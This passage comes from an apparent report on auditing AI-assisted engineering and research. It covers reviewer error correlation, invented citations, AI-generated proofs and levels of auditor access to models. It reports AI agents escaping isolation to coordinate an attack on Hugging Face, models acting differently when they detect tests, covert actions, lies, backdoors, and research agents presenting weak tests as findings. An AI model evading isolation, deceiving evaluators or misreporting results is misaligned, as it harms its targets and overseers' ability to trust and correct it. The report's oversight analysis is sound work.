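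| Reviewers, each missing 10% | All miss, if unrelated | All miss, if difficulty varies smoothly | All miss, if some errors defeat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.20% | 4.65% |
| 9 | practically 0 | 0.94% | 4.64% |

Both correlated columns use a ρ of 0.4375, but adding AI reviewers keeps helping in one and stops helping almost at once in the other. An auditor cannot tell which case applies by testing reviewers in pairs, and so has to test at least three on the same errors before relying on a larger panel.

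Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate what an internal audit would find if it checked one AI agent with a second agent from the same model family. In their modelled example, the audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, counting only the types of fault that leave a trace in the logs. They assumed that 90% of the misses were common-cause, which gives a catch rate of 9.9%, and that the internal team reported 60% of what it caught. Other plausible assumptions gave results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The direction of the result seems right, but the 5.9% figure is not a finding about real audits.

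A person and an AI system probably have less in common than two AI systems do. Yang and colleagues report that the human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. The humans missed 50% and the model missed 28.1%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 14.1% of the bugs, but both missed 17.9%. With these numbers, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.17. This is probably too low, because the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and the humans' 50% miss rate reflects how the researchers assembled the benchmark.

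The consultancy can measure the correlation between its reviewers' misses by giving the same 50 seeded errors to an engineer and an AI reviewer separately. Suppose the engineer misses 15 and the AI misses 10. If their misses were unrelated, about three errors would get past both. If eight do, ρ is about 0.55, and together the reviewers catch 42 of the 50 instead of 47. With so few errors the estimate is rough, but the eight shared misses still show what kind of mistake gets through.

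The engineer should also finish reading and record any objections before seeing the AI's comments, because the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment looked mainly at the places flagged in the review they were given. This takes some time, but it keeps the engineer's search for errors independent of the AI's.

Both reviewers should also work from the original drawings and loads, as the auditor did when recalculating the fin plate. Even then, if the drawing leaves out the gap, the assistant, the AI reviewer and the engineer may all use 50 mm, and the error may go unnoticed until the erector tries to fit the beam.

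## Auditing research done with AI

The auditor could compare the consultancy's calculations with Eurocode 3. A research paper is supposed to contain something new, so there is no code to compare it with. Suppose the consultancy wants to use a formula for the stiffness of joints between beams and column webs. The formula comes from a paper whose authors used AI to search the literature, analyse test data and write the text. Before any engineer relies on it, the auditor would:

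1. Split the paper into single statements, and sort them into results of data analysis, reports of earlier work, and interpretations that combine the two.
2. Trace each statement to the data, code or publication that supports it.
3. Rerun the analysis from the original data.
4. Check that each reference exists and supports the sentence that cites it.
5. Establish which ideas came from the AI system, which from the researchers and which from earlier work.

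The last step is partly about credit, but it also affects the evidence. If the AI system took the formula from an older paper, that paper can't count as independent support for it.

### Judging a paper statement by statement

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's AI research system in this way, with experts scoring its statements. Kosmos takes a dataset and a research goal, alternates data analysis with literature searches for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication. The researchers extracted 102 statements from three reports. Expert scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

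| Type of statement | Statements | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

(The paper gives the percentages and the total, and these are the only whole numbers that fit them.)

Another Kosmos result shows how an interpretation can go further than sound data allow. The system analysed chemicals in the brains of mice that cooling had protected from injury. It found that the raw materials for nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had decreased while finished nucleotides had increased. It also found publications describing nucleotide recycling as a way for cells to save energy in the cold. It then inferred that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides and not making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that showing the brains were not making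 new nucleotides needs measurements over time, and the dataset had only one set of levels for each mouse.

The study included only 19 interpretations, so the true rate for that type could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. The developer also ran the study and chose the three reports. Because the experts searched for support themselves, the 82.1% for literature measures how often the statements were right. A correct statement may still cite a paper that doesn't support it.

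Rechecking a whole Kosmos run would take about 700 hours of expert work, which is impractical. In an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses, and the researchers estimate 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. An auditor should therefore check every interpretation and a random sample of the rest. There are few interpretations, they are wrong more often than the rest, and readers usually act on them.

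### Rerunning the analysis

Authors can change a paper or its code during an audit, so the auditor first specifies which version the audit covers. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which covers ten results that OpenAI published in August, specifies the date of the manuscript, the snapshot of the code repository and the version of the proof checker. For the stiffness formula, the auditor would also need the raw test data, the version of the statistics software and a list of any tests that the authors left out.

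If the code reproduces the published numbers, the auditor knows where they came from. Those numbers may still not answer the research question, as an experiment on AI agents illustrates.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when the nature of the data given to a certain type of model has changed. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days per question, $3,000 worth of model use, rented processors and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' write-ups as they would conference submissions.

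The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They supplied a script that reproduced every result, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. People intervened only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

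The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas, dropped them after quick tests on small or hand-picked datasets, and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no usable one existed. An auditor who only reran the script would have found nothing wrong with either paper. To find this kind of fault, the auditor needs someone who knows what evidence would settle the question.

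The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside tool was more lenient with early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. An auditor should therefore ask for every review a paper received. Neither paper was good, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers recognise bad research or reject everything.

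Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred approaches. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the scores may already be too low for current systems, but the distinction between working code and a sound conclusion applies to any model.

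### References that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references. Checking whether a publication exists is the easiest part of the audit to automate, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The software extracted the title from each reference, searched for it in two large databases of publications, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works, such as websites, and the software corrected badly extracted titles and searched again. It looked up the remaining 1.54% in Google Scholar.

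Some real publications still fail such a search, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted the failure rate that existed before language models were common. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. For August 2025, they estimate that 0.27% of references were invented in a sample of peer-reviewed biomedical papers and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law preprints (papers posted before peer review).

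Reviewers seldom catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, after three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The data come from GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools. It scanned 4,841 papers, and its own staff confirmed each case. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a Lancet study found invented references in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

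Most papers with invented references contain only a few, which makes spot checks unreliable. If two of a paper's 50 references are invented, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 64% chance of missing both. The auditor should run the whole list through software and have a person check whatever it flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, reports a manual check of 464 suspicious references that confirmed only 30 as invented.

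One of those 30 had the correct title and venue of a real paper but none of the correct authors. Software that searches only for titles, like that used by Zhao and colleagues, would accept it, so an auditor should also check the authors, year and venue.

No database search can show whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it, so the auditor has to read the source. For the stiffness formula, a genuine paper about joints to column flanges would pass every automatic check but be useless as evidence about column webs.

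### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, with claimed results on 372 problems. The next day the company withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14 to correct faults in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

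Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised 300 of the main results in Lean, covering about 42% of the 719 remaining manuscripts. The others rest on written arguments alone, and OpenAI warns that some could have problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that OpenAI hasn't formalised.

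The number of attempts affects how far those proofs can be trusted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had put about 4,000 problems to the model. If it had failed on about 3,600 of them, and 2% of those failures had looked like convincing proofs, about 70 false results would have ended up among the successes. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, which would help outsiders judge how well the company filtered out false proofs.

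Lean's checker confirms the steps of a formalised proof, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the manuscript claims. This is much harder for some results than for others. The most famous result in the collection concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library, and that an outsider has rerun the check. In another manuscript, the theorem requires a two-dimensional object, but *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out, and OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges, that the formal version omits this condition. Omitting a condition can strengthen a theorem about all objects that meet it, but it can weaken a theorem that such an object exists, making it easier to prove.

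Experts make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 theorems. AI models then searched for errors, and the mathematicians confirmed mistakes in 11 of the formal versions. In seven more cases, the published theorem itself was false as written, usually because it lacked a trivial assumption. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalises whole papers automatically. Four experts compared its output with 20 papers and found 21 mismatches, all in proofs that Lean had accepted.

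An auditor can find a mismatch between a theorem and its formal version by reading the final formal statement and the definitions behind it, without reading the whole proof. *LeanReviewBench* mentions a theorem on Brownian motion (random movement) that depends on 227 other items, from which a software tool selected 14 for a person to check. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool that matches a paper's theorems with their formal versions. The tool classified about 92% of 98 test items correctly, so it can guide an auditor's reading but can't replace it.

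Formal and written proofs can also differ. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The result may be true even though the published explanation has not been verified, but a mathematician who wants to build on the paper's method would need the explanation to be right as well.

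In November five outside physicists made this distinction openly about OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. They confirmed that the Lean statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. That is a good audit conclusion because a reader can see exactly what the physicists checked.

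Some of the manuscripts rely on others in the collection. Leech and colleagues point to a claimed answer to one of the best-known open questions about equations, whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The claimed answer depends on two other new results in the same release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. An auditor could list which manuscripts rely on which, and start with the ones that the most others depend on.

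### Which ideas came from where

In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its announcement of the August results, OpenAI says that a model generated the arguments, and that people helped prepare the manuscripts and take responsibility for their correctness. This describes how people and the model divided the work, but contains little about earlier mathematicians. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results use ideas from recent publications without properly citing them, although OpenAI had claimed "no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

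One of the two is about how densely spheres can be packed. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says its central argument comes from a 2016 paper he co-wrote. OpenAI's manuscript cites that paper, but only for a preliminary step, according to *ThanksNOTgiving*, a flyingpenguin blog post that is very critical of the company. The reference would pass checks that it exists and that it supports the sentence citing it, so only someone who knew the 2016 paper would notice if the manuscript drew more from it than that step.

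The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery is harder to settle because the earlier work was unpublished. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in the genes of viruses. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

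Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years but had not published their work. They had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. He raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports both accounts.

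An auditor could split the announcement into statements just as with a paper:

- **The system exists.** Neither side disputes this.
- **It was new.** Anthropic was the first to publish, as far as anyone has said, but Mestre says his team had found the central feature more than a year earlier. If his dated files confirm this, the system was new to the literature but not to science.
- **Claude found it without help.** This depends on the exact prompts, which Anthropic's report did not include, on the agents' logs and on what was in the training data.
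- **It could become a gene-editing tool.** Anthropic only suspects this, and hasn't yet determined what the viral sequences do.

Matching findings don't show that one came from the other. Two groups that search similar genetic data for the same kind of enzyme may well notice the same pattern. A useful test would be to repeat the search with the original prompts, using a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre's team made its discovery. If that version also found the pattern, the result could be explained without a leak. If it didn't, the test would prove little, because an older model might be worse at the search.

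The evidence so far doesn't settle the dispute, and Anthropic holds most of the evidence that would. Researchers can at least protect themselves in such disputes by keeping dated records of their findings and of what they gave to each AI system.

### Peer review and the volume of papers

OpenAI says the average result in its October release took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Even at one week each, a specialist would need about eight years to check the roughly 420 manuscripts without a Lean proof. Some are also hard to read. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

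Peer review was never designed to find every error. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021 the conference gave some papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues note that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. They add that somebody who generates papers with little effort can submit many and report only the acceptances. The auditor of an AI-written paper should therefore ask how many other papers its authors submitted.

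Journals, funders and conferences have mostly responded by making authors responsible. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has held that an AI system can't be an author and that authors must disclose their use of one. The ICLR machine-learning conference required disclosure for its 2026 meeting and held authors responsible for anything false that a model had written. In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health went further and stopped considering grant applications that AI had substantially developed. It also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, which reduces the number its reviewers have to read. It had already barred reviewers from using generative AI to write their critiques.

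Disclosure rules depend on honesty, which some organisers have tried to test. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists a conference that caught AI-written reviews by hiding prompts in the papers it sent to reviewers. In mathematics, an independent advisory group recommended that companies name the model and publish the prompts behind a result. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that OpenAI consulted the group before its October release but did not name the model. It also reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts, but Leech and colleagues say OpenAI supplied them for ten results.

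An auditor learns very little from a sentence disclosing that the authors used AI. To check the stiffness formula, the auditor would need the prompts, model version, raw data and code, and few authors will have kept all of these unless somebody required it before the work began.

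## What auditors can learn at each level of access to the model

Researchers can keep the prompts, code and data that an auditor of their paper will need. The consultancy can't do the same for its assistant's model, because the supplier built the model and decides how much outsiders may see. The access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can count wrong drafts from the drafts alone, but may need to look inside the model to find out whether it behaves differently during tests.

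### Five kinds of access

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can measure how often it is wrong, test whether rewording a question changes the answer, and compare this month's answers with last month's. The developer can widen this black-box access considerably without exposing the model's internals. It can show the chain of thought, which is the working a model writes before its answer, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or provide a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class all of these as black-box access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The main weakness of black-box access is that auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch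 on some behaviour.

Even ordinary access exposes the developer to some risk. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which outsiders used such access to extract training data, train imitations of a model or defeat its safeguards.

The next level of access adds output probabilities. Suppose the assistant is about to write the distance e in the fin-plate calculation and gives the wrong value, "50", a probability of 0.3 and the correct value, "60", a probability of 0.7. From one run, the auditor learns that three drafts in ten would go wrong at that point. Estimating that rate from outputs alone would leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, even after 100 runs. Probabilities are less informative for models that write long working before they answer. The working usually determines the final figure, so that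 figure has a probability close to 1 even if another run would have produced a different one. Sharing probabilities also creates a risk for the developer, because outsiders can use them to calculate details of the model's design, such as its size.

At the next level, the auditor can examine the model's activations and weights. A model computes its answer in layers, each transforming the numbers from the layer before. The activations are these intermediate numbers, which change with the input, and the weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine the calculation. An auditor with activations can train a small program, called a probe, to find patterns in them, such as a pattern that accompanies false statements. The auditor can then investigate whether the model's internal state conflicts with what it writes, or whether a reported answer really came from the question asked.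 This level is the riskiest for the developer, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the auditor analyse them through a controlled interface or on site.

An auditor who can retrain the model, usually by fine-tuning it on extra examples, can find out whether safety training removed an ability or only stopped the model from showing it. The auditor can also see what a customer with the same access might turn the model into. By giving an auditor this access, the developer risks leaking a method for undoing the model's safeguards.

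Finally, the developer can give auditors access to its training data, internal documents and staff. Only the training data can settle whether a model had already seen a test question and its answer. Internal reports show whether a published safety score came from a version with the filters on, and staff can explain how they put a dataset together. In a 2025 exercise, researchers planted an objective in a model. Teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team with only its outputs did not. Giving auditors this access exposes the developer's methods of choosing data, which competitors could copy, and lists of known vulnerabilities, which attackers could use.

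### Three levels for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match each to a standard the code mentions. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
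|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, chain of thought, earlier and helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Output probabilities, control of sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients (how small internal changes affect the result), unrestricted fine-tuning, the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, statements about internal tests, how safeguards work | Methods of internal tests, settings for tools | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports |
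| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or a release that depends on the result |

Fine-tuning comes before activations here because a developer can retrain a model on an auditor's examples without showing the auditor its internals. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but includes the weights themselves in AL3.

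The levels are a proposal, and they describe more access than evaluators have usually received. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). They consider AL2 clearly within reach for the leading companies.

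The access levels rise with the danger of the model, but the access an auditor needs also depends on the question. Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind of access can generally replace another. For example, a backdoor is very hard to detect from outputs, even when the auditor has all the training documents. They do accept some substitutions, such as giving auditors output probabilities instead of extra days, because the probabilities give firmer results from fewer runs.

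### Whether data and computing power can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested such trades by simulating audits. In each simulation, the auditor was a probe that took whatever it could see of a model and predicted the property under audit. The researchers varied three resources:

- access, meaning how many of the model's layers the probe could see, starting from the output and working inwards;
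- data, meaning how many queries or replies the probe had to work with;
- computing power, meaning how many adjustable numbers the probe contained.

Researchers trained probes for every combination of access and data, with 64 runs of each, and scored them on held-out cases. They then drew contour lines through combinations with equal scores. If one line passes through both a combination with high access and little data and one with low access and plenty of data, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other. If the lines run parallel to a resource's axis, adding more of that resource doesn't help.

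**Fairness gaps.** The first task was to estimate how differently a yes/no classifier treats two groups, a = 1 and a = 0. For a classifier f, the gap is

gap = | average of f(x) when a = 1 − average of f(x) when a = 0 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data and allowed the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With fairly large probes, using more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Using a bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Seeing all the layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small improvement makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone.

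**Manipulated answers.** The auditor sends a query, and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different one. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and chose each substitute query to be as close as possible to the original while producing the opposite answer with similar confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

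With only the yes/no answer, the probe's score stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. Averaged over the amounts of data and sizes of probe, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the last internal layer 0.06 and the first 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The average with everything visible was therefore only about 0.69, though the best combinations did better. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little gain.

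The dishonest developer in this experiment handed over real activations from the wrong query. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking activations across many layers would be harder than flipping an answer, but they didn't test this. An auditor with another way to access the same model, such as an ordinary customer account, could also send the same queries through both and compare the answers, which the simulation didn't allow.

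**Lies by language models.** The third task used recorded replies from four openly available models, Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A user had asked whether a statement was true, and separate instructions had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

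| What the probe could see | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The internal layer nearest the output as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using thirty times as many replies almost made up for the missing layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Results differed widely between models. From the text alone, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so full access helped much more on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model on which extra replies could fully replace the layers.

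An auditor should be careful about relying on the 0.90 result. It required 3,000 replies already labelled as lies or honest answers, which an auditor of a commercial model would seldom have. The experiment may also overstate how much access to the layers helps. The text-only probe used a compressed count of the words and word fragments in the question and reply, without their order, and a reader who understood the sentences might do better even without that access.

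The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. In one, a model denies knowing something after the user has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. With all the layers and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed-answer lies, the Llama and Mistral probes scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Once the probes had access to internal layers, adding training replies usually made their scores on new lies slightly worse. The probes may have partly learned to detect the internal pattern that an instruction to deceive produces, which won't appear in a model that lies without such an instruction.

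The researchers conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together for each audit question. Their three tasks don't show what mixture is right for other questions. Two used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used a benchmark and models of at most 72 billion parameters. The contour maps show the best of the 64 runs on the test cases, which somewhat overstates how well every combination performs. But the simulated audits probably understate what a skilled auditor could do with the same resources, because the researchers tried only one general design of probe.

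### How narrow terms limited the Hugging Face investigation

Auditors negotiate more than access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and the terms of the investigation.

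The auditors' access was generous in some ways. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, 1.2 million message board entries, and about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. The main limits were on the questions, the dates and the right to publish.

| Term | What it left out |
|---|---|
| Seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request | Whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate |
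| A period set by OpenAI, 26 June to 13 July | The agents' use of similar message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| No queries to the main model | Any experiment on how that model would have acted under different instructions |
| Data on request, with no direct access to OpenAI's systems | Anything the investigators didn't know to ask for |
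| OpenAI's right to redact non-public information, except the broad scope and terms | Some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, and all but 30 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so its own researchers couldn't query it either. METR stated on the report's first page that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those METR marked.

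For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds agents that attacked Hugging Face, but can miss those that only talked about it. After the investigators objected that this was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor of the consultancy could similarly pick drawings at random from a building site and check that each has a matching calculation in the files the consultancy handed over.

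The investigators also had only six days, too little time to read that many long transcripts themselves, so they had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the attackers ran on the same model. One of the reading agents summarised an attacker's deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no sign of deliberate deception in the analysis but couldn't rule it out.

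METR also says it was aware while drafting that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its judgment calls, though it stands by its conclusions. The report is good evidence about what the agents did on that message board in one week. It isn't evidence that OpenAI's other agents behaved any better, since the terms excluded that question.

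### The dispute over access

Developers' first argument for restricting access is that what they would expose is valuable. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, consulted 39 experts and listed seven kinds of risk. Somebody could steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or learn to bypass its safeguards. Evaluators could also expose information by accident, lose their login details or keep their access after the work ends. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outsiders may be unable to repeat a developer's tests when the method depends on trade secrets or equipment that the developer can't safely share.

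There are practical problems too. Staff have to supervise the visitors, an evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another, and a four-week evaluation can delay a release. The developer may change the model during those four weeks, so the evaluators end up testing a version that nobody will use.

Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. These measures are more convincing for documents and activations than for fine-tuning, where an evaluator learns exactly how to undo a safeguard and can't unlearn it. Technical methods that let a developer prove something about a model without revealing the model itself might eventually settle part of the argument.

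Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the research institute AVERI, argues that outputs are becoming worse evidence because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave better in tests. In an experiment with OpenAI's older model o3, removing the model's reasoning about a possible test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another condition, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning.

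Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model, it found written signs that the model had recognized a test at a rate of 0.8%, and signs that appeared only in the activations at a rate of 6.5%.

Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations. It also asks that they be able to suppress a model's internal signs of being in a test if the company can, and that they have the same access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that they don't need it.

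Apollo Research tests models for deception, so it would benefit from wider access. Its figures also come mostly from experiments that developers ran or helped to run. Outsiders with normal access can't repeat these experiments, which makes the figures harder to trust but is also a fair argument for giving outsiders more access. Goyal and colleagues' results are a better reason for caution, because a probe that works on one kind of lie can fail completely on another. The 6.5% may also be too low or too high if the tools that produced it work better on some kinds of test than on others.

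Equal access seems the most reasonable of the three requests. If a company's own testers had to look at the activations before they trusted a result, an outsider who sees only outputs can't confirm it. The access owed also depends on the question, so a company that relied on outputs alone would owe outsiders only access to outputs. Some companies have begun to invite embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with continuing access, though Goyal and colleagues expect outside auditors with less access to be more independent.

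### What the consultancy's auditor can do with outputs only

The consultancy has less than AL1 access. Its auditor can test only the commercial product, with the supplier's filters and usage limits in place, and may not see the model's full chain of thought. To check the claim that every signed calculation complies with the code, the auditor will learn more from another 400 drafts than from the model's activations, because the error rate is an average over outputs, like the fairness gap. Even complete access to the weights wouldn't reveal the missing 10 mm gap if nobody had given the model the drawing.

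The consultancy can also give the auditor access to everything around the model, including its standing instructions, templates, logs, drawings and original drafts. Many faults start in this material. If a template leaves out the line for the gap, the auditor can find the omission in an afternoon by reading the template.

From outputs alone, the auditor also can't tell whether the model has already seen a published worked example. They can't be sure when the supplier has changed the model either, which is why Yang and Wang couldn't explain Claude Opus 5's sudden drop on their impossible problems. To notice such a change, the consultancy could keep 50 unpublished joints with known answers and run them every week. If the number of wrong answers jumped from two to ten, it should stop using the drafts until it had rechecked a fresh sample, whatever the cause.

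The consultancy would do better to ask its supplier for modest things than for white-box access. A named model version, notice before it changes, the training data cutoff date and a promise to keep the version available throughout an audit would put little burden on the supplier and reveal no secrets. Output probabilities are also worth requesting, and some developers have offered them before.

If the supplier refuses, the consultancy could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It could then store one fixed version, and its auditor could inspect the activations and rerun any draft. The replacement might draft less accurately, so the consultancy should first have both models draft the same few hundred joints and compare the errors.

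## Verifying a developer's claims without seeing the model

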